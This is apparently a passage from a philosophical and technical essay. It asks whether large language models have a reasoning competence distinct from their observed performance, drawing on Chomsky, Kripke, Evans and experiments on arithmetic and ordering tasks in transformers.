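# Whether Language Models Have a Reasoning Competence Distinct from Their Observed Behavior

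## Competence, performance and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. These programs power ChatGPT and similar assistants, and people now give them problems ranging from school arithmetic to research mathematics. When a model gives a wrong answer, some people conclude that it can't do that kind of problem, while others say that it can but something got in the way this time. The second view assumes that the model has an ability distinct from the answers it gives, and it isn't obvious what in a neural network that ability would be.

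Linguists and psychologists distinguished competence from performance long before language models existed. *Competence* is what a system has inside it that would let it meet the standard of a task. *Performance* is the system's actual output, scored against that standard. A *performance error* is a wrong output that a system produces despite having the competence, because of something outside that competence. "Has inside it" can mean several things, which the next section separates.

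Suppose a bookkeeper who knows column addition adds forty six-digit figures by hand, forgets a carry, and gets a total that is 1,000 short. We wouldn't conclude that she can't add, because she can state the rule, finds the slip when she rechecks the column, and makes more slips when she is tired or the column is long. Someone who had misunderstood carrying would make the same kind of mistake on every page. If a language model gives a total that is 1,000 short, anyone who wants to excuse the error in the same way has to identify something in the network that corresponds to the bookkeeper's grasp of column addition, and something else that went wrong.

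### Where the distinction comes from

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, gave the distinction its modern form by defining competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". His theory described an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction, wandering attention or slips. Real speakers have these limitations, and their ordinary talk is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan mid-sentence, so linguists have to infer the rules a speaker has mastered from this imperfect record. Asking speakers isn't enough, because they are mostly unaware of these rules and can be wrong about them.

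One of Chomsky's examples is the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers lose the thread, yet the phrase follows the rules of English, because the students recognized the boy and the boy pointed out the man. Chomsky classed such phrases as grammatical but not "acceptable", and he assigned acceptability to the study of performance. He argued that no rule of grammar could exclude them, because the same rules also produce ordinary sentences. Memory would explain the difficulty, since a reader has to keep one unfinished clause in mind while starting a second inside it. If so, people should cope much better when the clauses pile up at the end of the sentence, as in "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", and they do. The memory explanation therefore predicts which sentences will cause trouble, rather than only excusing failures afterward.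 Anyone who attributes a language model's mistake to performance should likewise have to offer an explanation that predicts which inputs will cause mistakes.

*Finitary Models of Language Users*, a 1963 chapter by Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller, compares a listener who gets lost in a nested sentence to a person who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly but can't do many sums in their head. It then describes two imaginary devices. Device F stores the rules of arithmetic but has working space for only some sums. Device F* is designed to do exactly those sums and no others. The two devices succeed and fail on the same questions, but if they are given more memory, F can solve longer sums without further instruction, while F* has to be redesigned. Miller and Chomsky concluded that only a device like F can be a serious model of a person, because people also improve in this way when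 they get pencil and paper.

### From grammar to reasoning

Psychologists later applied the distinction to reasoning, and *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) reviews the resulting debate at length. In the 1970s and 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which people broke elementary rules of probability. In the best-known experiment, subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and ranked statements about her by probability. Among subjects with no training in statistics, 89% judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, though the first cannot be more probable than the second. In a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school, 85% made the same error.

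The pessimistic interpretation, as Samuels and colleagues call it, is that people lack the competence for such problems and rely on a collection of simple heuristics. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, by contrast, argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that ordinary reasoners' competence is intact and their errors are failures of performance. Researchers now debate much the same two options for language models.

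Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of people five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and gave another group the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. Samuels and colleagues see little to worry about in this result, since five seconds is too short for the calculation. They find another experiment more disturbing, in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 45% among people who had seen 65 and 25% among people who had seen 10, although they must have known that the wheel was irrelevant. A tight time limit is a believable outside cause for the wrong products, but it is much harder to find an outside cause for the wheel's effect on the estimates.

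Even excusable errors, like those in the multiplication task, can give evidence of the procedure that produced them. Both groups guessed far too low, and the group that started from the small numbers guessed lower. Tversky and Kahneman had predicted this pattern for people who multiply the first few numbers and then adjust the result upward by too little.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to machines without using the word "knowledge", which is awkward for a network. They define performance as how closely behavior matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can pass a test without the competence it is meant to measure, while anxiety can make a competent student fail. They complain that researchers readily suspect language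 models of succeeding without competence but hardly ever consider that a competent model might fail.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, is more hesitant. Many human failures have temporary causes that an experimenter can control, and he doubts that the known ways of underestimating a model are quite equivalent. He suggests that the nearest equivalent would be a network that has a mechanism for the right computation and another mechanism that competes with it for influence over the output. Checking for this requires some idea of how the network gets from a question to an answer.

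### How a language model computes an answer

Virtually all current language models use a design called the transformer. Suppose the input is "36 + 59 =".

The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. Some models treat 36 as one token and others as two, which matters for arithmetic. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. Each token position has its own running vector, called the *residual stream*, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. A large model has dozens of layers.

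Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which move information between positions. At the equals sign, for instance, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each position a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream there. This is how information about 36 and 59 reaches the position where the model has to produce the answer.

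The second part is the *MLP* (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of *neurons*. In the simplest version, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the vector and passes the result through a function that keeps it at or near zero unless the sum is high enough. When the neuron is active, it adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active it is. If x is the vector that enters a layer at one position, the commonest design computes

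x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Everything is addition into a shared vector, so many components can each push the answer a little way, and none of them has to produce it alone.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. Each run from input to next token is called a *forward pass*. If 95 is a single token, the model has to produce the whole answer in one pass.

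Training repeatedly adjusts the network's billions of weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Any method the network has for adding numbers came out of that process, not from a rule written by a programmer, so researchers have to discover it afterwards.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Models get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. The program appends each new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so later passes can use those results. Researchers call this written working a *chain of thought*, and developers now train many models to produce a lot of it before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who found that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass and that each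 extra written step, in principle, extends what they can compute.

This looks a lot like giving device F pencil and paper, but written column addition breaks a long sum into many one-digit sums, which a network could manage without any general method for adding long numbers in a single pass. If a model succeeds only with written steps, the competence may belong to the written procedure alone.

Commercial products also surround the model with other software, which can use external tools, among other things. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, calls this software a "harness". If the harness sends 36 + 59 to a calculator, a correct answer is no evidence about how the network adds.

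### Three ways to add two numbers

An *algorithm* is a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its range by the same steps. Column addition is one. Write the first number as 10a₁ + a₀ and the second as 10b₁ + b₀. Then:

- the last digit of the answer is the remainder of a₀ + b₀ after division by 10;
- the carry c is 1 if a₀ + b₀ is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise;
- the digits in front are a₁ + b₁ + c.

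For 36 + 59, the last digit is 5, the carry is 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 gives 9, so the answer is 95. The steps refer to the last digits as a₀ and b₀, never as 6 and 9. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, describes computer programs as largely sets of operations over variables. Because its steps are operations over variables, the procedure works equally well on combinations of digits it has not been applied to before.

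A *lookup table* stores each question with its answer. To add any two numbers from 10 to 99, it needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, which a modern network could easily store. For two ten-digit numbers, it would need about 8 × 10¹⁹. Miller and Chomsky used a similar count to argue against a statistical model of language that predicts each word from the previous k words. With a vocabulary of D words, there are up to Dᵏ contexts, and no one could collect enough text to estimate the probabilities. Millière and Rathkopf would not call a table of memorized sums competent at addition, however many it got right, because it has no method to apply to new sums.

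A *heuristic* is a rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favors some answers, without settling the answer alone. Three made-up heuristics apply to 36 + 59. The first favors answers from 80 to 98 when one number is in the thirties and the other is in the fifties. The second favors answers that end in 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leaves 85 and 95. The third favors answers above 90 when the tens are as before and both last digits are above 5, so only 95 fits all three. A *bag of heuristics* is a large number of such rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer, in no set order. The residual stream would suit such a mechanism fairly well, since neurons already add their contributions into it.

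Suppose the training text contained every two-digit sum except those with 59 in them. The lookup table has no entry for 36 + 59 and can at best return the answer to a nearby sum, such as 36 + 58. The algorithm gets 36 + 59 right and is as reliable on it as on any other sum. The bag of heuristics will probably get it right too, because its rules about fifties and final nines came from other sums and still apply. It should struggle on inputs that its rules don't cover, such as much larger numbers, or on sums where one rule is missing or too weak. Without the third rule above, 85 ties with 95, so this bag would sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

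Success on unseen sums is therefore strong evidence against a mere lookup table, but much weaker evidence for an algorithm over a good bag of heuristics. Failure on longer numbers is also ambiguous, because a network may use column addition for two-digit numbers but have no mechanism for handling a third digit.

### Why the answers alone leave the question open

All three mechanisms can score 100% on the 8,100 two-digit sums. A bigger test makes some mechanisms less plausible, but every test is finite, and for any finite list of sums, many different procedures give the same answers on the list and different answers outside it. Wrong answers are also compatible with more than one mechanism. A model that fails on twelve-digit numbers might be like F, which has the rules but too little space, or like F*, which has no further ability. It might also be a bag of heuristics with no patterns that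 work for those numbers.

Behavior still provides evidence about competence. Experimenters can test a model on unseen sums, give it extra working space and examine the size of its errors, and a careful experimenter can learn a lot this way. But this evidence is indirect, because the claim at issue is about what the network contains. Psychologists studying people mostly have to rely on such indirect evidence. Researchers who have a language model's weights can also record every number in a forward pass, train a small classifier to read quantities from those numbers, switch components off, or swap in values from a different sum and see whether the answer changes to match.

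## Stating which competence is claimed

Suppose a language model is told that Amy is in front of Bob and Carl is behind Bob, and it answers incorrectly when asked whether Amy is in front of Carl. Its developer says the model can put people in order but made a mistake. The developer might mean that the model gets such questions right in better circumstances, that the network contains a procedure for ordering, that the model's probabilities carry more information than its reply, or that the model can solve every problem of this kind. Researchers have proposed each of these as a definition of competence, and each needs different evidence.

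### Success under ideal conditions

If competence is the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, as Millière and Rathkopf define it, the developer is claiming that the model would reliably order people correctly under those conditions. Nobody can check this claim until someone specifies the conditions. For a person, a quiet room and enough time are uncontroversial, but for a model there is much more to specify.

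Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, and the wording of the prompt. Changing any of these can change a model's results while its weights stay the same. Harding and Sharadin admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If evaluators always kept some surrounding software in place, it would make sense to count that software as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin would also treat adding very complex software as creating a new model. Two people can therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about the ability, because one counts written reasoning as a favorable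 condition and the other counts it as an addition to the model.

An account of capabilities should give weight to reliable success and exclude success by coincidence, while allowing that an ability can stay the same when the method of eliciting it changes. Harding and Sharadin suggest that people in machine learning usually credit a model with a capability if there is some set of conditions in which it succeeds reliably, a standard they find too generous. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will be right without adding the numbers. They also imagine a man called Kevin who separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may do well because he has seen these vases before and remembers the labels, or because he sorts them by wear and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries.

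Coincidence is harder to exclude than these examples suggest. Harding and Sharadin concede that if Kevin had memorized every Ming vase, or had a heuristic that worked on all vases, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries. By that standard, a model with a complete table of the 8,100 two-digit sums can add two-digit numbers. Millière and Rathkopf object that lookup tables fail on new sums, but a complete table leaves no new two-digit sums to try. The disagreement is partly about which sums count as addition, so anyone who claims the ability should state the range of problems it covers.

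### Knowledge inside the network

Millière and Rathkopf also give a more common definition of competence as the internal knowledge underlying a capacity, citing the psychologist Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Firestone worried that differences in how researchers administer tasks to people and to machines can hide what either is competent to do.

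In a network, "knowledge" has to refer to something in the weights or in the numbers computed from them, such as a rule the network applies or a state it tracks. For the ordering problem, the network might link one comparison to the next until it has connected Amy and Carl, or it might work out each person's position in the line. The developer's claim is true if a mechanism like this produces the network's correct answers, and false if they come from something else, such as a habit of answering yes. Harding and Sharadin allow for claims of this kind, since they let the standard of success apply to a model's internal states as well as its output.

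### Information in the probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023) suggested in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, it is the information in the probabilities they assign to text. Their performance would be how they respond to prompts. To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, an experimenter can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare its probabilities for "are" and "is". The experimenter can instead quote that phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next, but then the model must also report on its own predictions, which it may do badly.

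Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to favor "The archer released the arrow" over "The archer released the interview" in one task, and "Every child has studied" over "Every child have studied" in another. Comparing probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case. The results of the two methods also agreed less as the prompts moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on such a prompt can't prove that it lacks the generalization being tested.

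The linguist Roni Katzir took the opposite view in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023), arguing that a model's failures are failures of its competence. Hu and Levy take his reason to be that the weights and the preceding text completely determine the next-word probabilities, so a model, unlike a person, can't recover from an error by taking more time. They point out that adding examples to the prompt, or letting the model write out its reasoning, can correct errors. Katzir could reply that both methods change the input, and that the model still failed on the original one.

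None of these experiments involved reasoning, and the models are now old, but the proposal extends easily to yes/no questions about order. A model would have at least some of the relevant information if it gave "yes" a higher probability when the correct answer was yes than when it was no, even if "yes" was always the more probable answer. It would have none if its probabilities were unrelated to the correct answers. But the probabilities are still the network's output, and a lookup table or a bag of heuristics could produce the same ones.

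### Correct answers across a family of problems

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tie competence to all the problems that follow one rule, including larger problems and equivalent wordings. Take one problem and K + 1 ways of wording it, and let Cₖ be 1 if the model answers wording k correctly and 0 otherwise. They require

C₀ = C₁ = … = C_K = 1

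for every problem in the family. One wrong answer is enough to show that a model doesn't meet the condition, while no finite test can show that it does.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses a looser definition of the same type, in which a capability is a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failure is then not enough to diagnose a weakness, since an ambiguous question or a badly parsed answer may have caused it.

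Jiang and Zhai's test problems each describe a line of people by comparing every person with the next, in scrambled order. The model then answers a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The number of people doubles at each step from 4 to 1,024, with 200 problems at each size. Each problem has an original wording that uses only "in front of" and a second wording that turns some comparisons around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffles the text. The six base models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a "mini" version of each, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

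GPT-4.1 got at least 94.0% right on the original wording up to 128 names. At 1,024 names it got 77.5% right on the original and 68.5% on the rewording, and it got both right on only 56.8% of the pairs with two valid answers. If its answers to the two wordings were unrelated, it would get both right about 53% of the time, so success on one wording was a poor guide to success on the other. Some of the inconsistency is random, because GPT-4.1 samples its tokens. When Jiang and Zhai sent it the same prompt twice, its answers agreed 96.4% of the time over all sizes, compared with 87.9% for the two wordings. Replacing "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" had a larger effect, cutting accuracy on the original wording from 93.1% to 70.9% over all sizes. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of those left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

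Written reasoning helped a great deal. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 separately at several levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, it scored 99.9% on the original wording and 99.4% on the rewording with up to 1,024 names. At 2,048 names, it scored 94.0% and 65.0%, even though it had enough room to finish its reasoning. The drop could have been caused by the longer list or by a change in the method of rewording. Up to 1,024 names, the reversed comparisons all concerned people toward the back of the line, while at 2,048 they were scattered along it.

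A model can also answer the questions by a shortcut. The person at the very front appears in only one comparison, as the one in front, so a model that finds this sentence can answer without linking the comparisons. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model followed the chain. If the answer is wrong, the model might have failed to find the sentence or mishandled "behind", and Jiang and Zhai accept that their test can't identify the internal cause.

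Even consistent success can be misleading, as an earlier version of the test shows. That version mistakenly listed the names in the order of the line, which gave the answer away. After training on these problems, the smaller Qwen3.5 model got at least 99% right on both wordings at every size up to 2,048. Once Jiang and Zhai shuffled the list of names, the model got 62.3% right on the original wording and 66.1% on the rewording.

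### What the four definitions make of the result

If competence means correct answers across the whole family, GPT-5.4 doesn't have it. The model would fail this definition even without the problems at 2,048 names, because 99.4% isn't 100%. The bookkeeper who forgets a carry would fail it too. Under this definition, any wrong answer shows that the competence is missing, so the developer can't say that the model has the ability but slipped. The looser definition allows for slips, but someone has to decide how many failures a stable pattern can contain.

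GPT-5.4 can order people very well under ideal conditions, if those include high reasoning effort and no more than 1,024 names. Without written reasoning, it scored only 77.1% on the original wording for the same numbers of names. The developer may have good reasons to exclude problems with 2,048 names as less than ideal, but has to set the conditions before seeing the results. If the developer excludes whatever the model got wrong, no result could count against the claim.

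GPT-5.4's answers don't show whether its probabilities contain the relevant information. In smaller models with public weights, the probabilities can contain information that the answers don't reflect. On problems with up to 32 names, the smaller Qwen3.5 model, before any extra training, answered "yes" to 96% of the originally worded questions and got 55.5% right, which is close to guessing. Jiang and Zhai then split its raw scores for the answers into a general lean toward "yes" (1.58) and a signal from the particular problem (0.63). That signal carried some information about the order of the people, but it was usually too weak to overcome the lean. By Hu and Levy's proposal, the model has some of the competence, though it plainly fails the test of correct answers across the family.

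It is still unclear whether GPT-5.4 contains a procedure for ordering. Its scores are compatible with a network that links the comparisons, one that looks for a single sentence, or one that does some of each. More consistent answers would not settle the question either. When Jiang and Zhai switched off some attention heads in another model, Qwen3-8B, agreement between its answers to the two wordings rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, but its accuracy fell on both.

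Only the definition of competence as internal knowledge concerns the inside of the network. The other three concern what a model outputs or would output, and quite different mechanisms could satisfy them. A developer who claims that GPT-5.4 succeeds with enough written reasoning can support this with a behavioral test after stating the conditions, but one who claims that the network has an ordering procedure that failed at 2,048 names needs evidence that the procedure exists.

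## Deciding whether the claim needs stable internal rules

A sceptic could say that the developer's claim about an ordering procedure in GPT-5.4 can't be true, because a network isn't the kind of thing that can have a procedure and fail to carry it out. The argument combines points from several philosophers, and it goes like this:

1. An output is a performance error only if there is some fact, apart from the outputs, about what the system was computing.
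2. In people, that fact is a rule they have internalized.
3. A trained network has only its weights, and the weights produce its errors as well as its successes.
4. So a network has no competence apart from its behavior.

If the argument works, the developer's claim is false whatever researchers find in the network.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) supports the demand for a fact apart from the outputs. Kripke imagines a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person has always used the word "plus" for a different function, *quus*:

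x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the person's past sums fit both functions, so they can't show that the answer should have been 125 rather than 5.

Kripke argued that the person's disposition to say 125, even before anyone asked, does not establish that they were adding. Dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading to the end of them. Dispositions also include mistakes, because someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers. Asking what the person would say with a longer life, a better memory and no slips does not solve the problem, because we can only pick out the slips if we already assume that the person is adding, which is what we were trying to establish. The same answers also fit, without any slips, a function that equals the sum except where this person forgets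 to carry.

The same problem arises for a language model that adds numbers of up to twelve digits correctly but fails on longer ones. We can't tell from its outputs whether it is like device F, which only lacks space, or like F*. Saying that the model would add longer numbers correctly under ideal conditions doesn't help if "ideal" just means conditions in which it adds correctly.

Part of Kripke's puzzle doesn't arise for models, though. He asks what makes 125 the correct answer for this person, given what they meant by "plus". With a model, the evaluators supply the standard. They asked for a sum, and 36 + 59 is 95 whatever the network was computing, so they can call 85 wrong without knowing anything about the network. To call it a slip, they also have to describe the mechanism and what interfered with it, without relying on the right answer. "The network computed the carry, but a later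 component read it from the wrong position" is such a description, but "something stopped it from adding" isn't.

Kripke also pointed out that a real adding machine's movements alone don't determine which function it computes, because the machine is finite and can jam. He thought that the designer's intentions decide what counts as a malfunction. No designer chose the method that a language model uses to add, so researchers have to choose between descriptions of the network on ordinary scientific grounds. A network that computes quus must have some part that responds to whether a number has reached 57. Researchers can look for that part and test what happens when they remove it. Such experiments don't settle what a person means by "plus", but the developer's claim doesn't depend on that.

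So it is reasonable to require a fact separate from the outputs, at least when the claim is about knowledge inside the network. The other readings of competence do not need such a fact.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behavior that fits a rule from behavior that a rule guides. Behavior fits a rule whenever it conforms to it, but a rule guides people, in Quine's sense, only if they know it and can state it. Something can therefore fit a rule without knowing it. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* points out that we don't want to say a soap bubble knows calculus, and that we wouldn't seriously praise a man who falls over for his mastery of the laws of gravity.

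Quine challenged Chomsky by asking what would make it true that speakers follow one set of grammatical rules and not another. Many different sets produce exactly the same English sentences, and speakers can't state any of them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a similar example for networks. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to a rule about slitted and round pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules, but the one that fit would still only describe what the network does, without identifying anything inside the network that makes it do so.

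If competence requires being able to state the rules one follows, the sceptic's premise about people is false. The bookkeeper can explain carrying, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* notes that speakers can rarely if ever say what they know of their language's grammar. By this standard most people would have no competence in English, and the distinction between competence and performance would fail in the case for which Chomsky introduced it. The sceptic has to weaken the requirement to allow for what philosophers call *tacit knowledge*, where a rule guides people who can't state it. A network then can't be denied competence merely because nobody can find a written rule among its weights.

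The weaker requirement still has to exclude the soap bubble. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) distinguishes acting according to a rule from acting in virtue of it. Yetman's example is a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every possible route, or turned right at every corner because she finds right turns comfortable and happened to end up at the school. In the last case she conforms to the rule "take every right turn" without using it to find the school. Her arrival doesn't show which of these happened, and if she failed to arrive, she might still have had a map, since roadworks could have blocked the way.

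### A machine with every answer

The sceptic can also appeal to a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the conversation so far and prints its next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that it would have no intelligence, because all the intelligence was the programmers'.

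Block's machine is a good reason to distrust behavior as proof of competence, but it also counts against the sceptic's conclusion. Aunt Bertha and the machine give the same replies, so if only she understands them, understanding depends on something besides the replies, and competence must too. The example gives no reason to think a network's weights can't contain whatever the machine lacks.

Language models aren't literally machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that models memorize some of their training text word for word but also produce text found nowhere in it, and that they can memorize only a limited amount. Yetman describes a more controlled test by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello. At its best, the model made legal moves 99.99% of the time. When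 they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. A plain lookup table would have had no entry for many of those positions.

The result doesn't establish that the model learned the rules of Othello as a single procedure. According to Millière and Buckner, later studies suggest that it tracks the board with a bag of heuristics, meaning many local and sometimes conflicting rules whose results it combines. Researchers need to test the model's internal workings to decide between these possibilities.

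### One hundred entries or twenty-one

The philosopher Gareth Evans offered such a test in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a tiny invented language. It has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" means bald, "Fa" means that John is bald.

One speaker might know this language as a list of 100 entries, one for each sentence. Another might have 21 entries: ten for the meanings of the names, ten for the meanings of the predicates, and one for how to combine a name with a predicate. Both speakers understand the same 100 sentences in the same way, so asking them what the sentences mean won't show which set of entries each one has.

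Damage will distinguish the two speakers. If the speaker with the list loses an entry, they lose one sentence. If the speaker with shared entries loses the entry for "a", they lose all ten sentences about John. Losing the entry for "F" also removes ten sentences, and losing both entries removes 19, since "Fa" belongs to both groups. Losing the entry for combining names with predicates removes all 100. The speakers also learn differently. Suppose both learn a new name, "k", from a single sentence. The speaker with shared entries can now understand the other nine sentences about k, while the speaker with the list has to learn them one by one.

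Evans's idea provides an answer to Quine. The 21-entry theory is true of speakers if they have a state for each name and each predicate, and that state plays a part in their understanding of every sentence that contains the word. They don't have to be able to state the theory. Evans described these states as dispositions. Wright (1986), who criticized the account, noted that it makes the right theory of a language depend on the causal structure of its speakers' nervous systems. In *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987), Martin Davies put the requirement in causal terms. When several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, one component of the system must help to produce all of those outputs. Davies later called such a component a "causal common factor".

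Budding applies this requirement to language models. If one component handles every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, changing that component should change the answer for every wording of the question, whereas if the network memorized each wording separately, changing one answer should leave the others unchanged. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited weights in a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city, and its answers to differently worded prompts changed as well. After one such edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding treats this as convincing but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. However, this evidence concerns a stored fact, and a network can store a fact in one place without having a general method for reasoning.

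### The same test for addition

Suppose a network can add any two numbers from 00 to 99, which gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums. It might use a lookup table with 10,000 entries, or it might use column addition, with 100 stored facts about single digits, such as 6 + 9 = 15, and a rule for carrying. Assume that the column-addition network uses the same stored facts for both columns and stores 9 + 6 separately from 6 + 9. The two networks give the same 10,000 answers when intact, but damage can make their answers differ.

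| Damage | Sums affected | Effect on the answers |
|---|---:|---|
| The table loses its entry for 36 + 59 | 1 | No correct answer stored for this sum |
| The single-digit fact 6 + 9 becomes 14 | 199 | Too low by 1, 10 or 11 |
| The carry is always 0 | 4,500 | Too low by 10 |

The figure of 199 comes from 100 sums whose last digits are 6 and 9, such as 36 + 59, and 100 whose first digits are 6 and 9, such as 62 + 91, with 66 + 99 in both groups. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so the carry matters in 4,500 sums. With the carry stuck at 0, 36 + 59 gives 85.

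The size of the errors is as informative as their number. A researcher who thinks a component computes the carry can predict, before damaging it, which 4,500 sums will go wrong and by how much. If 4,500 unrelated sums went wrong by random amounts, the component would be important for addition but would not be computing the carry.

Shared causes don't always indicate an algorithm, because a heuristic is also a shared cause. A rule that favors answers ending in 5 when the last digits are 6 and 9 contributes to 100 sums. Removing it would weaken the correct answer in all of them, but would change the answer only where the other rules weren't strong enough to compensate. Removing the step that finds the last digit in column addition should produce wrong answers in all sums. In practice the contrast is less sharp, because a network may have several components that do the same job, and the results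 of experiments that damaged real models and tested them on arithmetic are not easy to interpret. Evans's test distinguishes a memorized list from everything else much better than it distinguishes an algorithm from a good set of heuristics.

It also shows what is wrong with the premise about weights. The weights produce both the errors and the successes, but so do the bookkeeper's neurons, and we still distinguish her grasp of carrying from her tiredness because they are different conditions in one brain. We can make the same distinction in a network if different parts or states of it are responsible for its successes and its errors. Millière and Rathkopf cite a case of this, in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition with remainders. They found that it had formed a general method while its memorized answers were still causing errors on new problems. Further training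 removed the memorized answers. This network, which the next section examines closely, is a counterexample to the sceptic because the same set of weights contained both the competence and something that interfered with it. Another model may produce its right and wrong answers in exactly the same way, and then the sceptic is right about that model.

### Rules as approximate descriptions

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his requirement, for a reason he took from Paul Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). In many networks, a concept is a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If inputs about coffee have no property in common that the network can respond to, the same component may not handle all of them.

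Budding replies that the inputs don't need an identical property. Language models give similar words similar vectors, and one mechanism can respond to a whole region of similar vectors. This seems right, and it is consistent with the success of Meng and colleagues' edits across different wordings. But similarity comes in degrees, so sharing a mechanism will often be a matter of degree too. Budding admits that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical pathways, and calls the evidence from such edits indirect.

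More generally, Smolensky thought that the exact laws of a network concern its units and connections, and that rules stated in ordinary concepts describe it only approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. If the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time to settle on an answer, its answers always follow Ohm's law. If it has too little time or the question is inconsistent, its answers depart from the law. The answers come from many small constraints, each of which favors certain combinations of answers, and no component of the network corresponds to Ohm's law.

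Does this network have a competence that it fails to show when it is rushed? Someone could say that competence is only a useful idealization, and that Ohm's law is a good one here. The philosopher Andy Clark discussed this possibility in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*. He describes a theory of competence as picking out a class of possible procedures without specifying which of them the system uses. Classical cognitive scientists expected the system's processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of that theory, but work on neural networks departed from this expectation.

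An idealization of this kind is informative if it predicts how errors will shrink as conditions improve. Smolensky's predicts that more settling time will bring the answers closer to Ohm's law, and the mathematics of the network explains why. The statement that GPT-5.4 "ideally" orders people correctly is less informative, because it gave no reason to expect the fall in accuracy at 2,048 names. Even a good idealization isn't a procedure inside the network. If the developer claims that the network contains such a procedure, something in the network has to carry out the steps.

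### Methods unlike a person's

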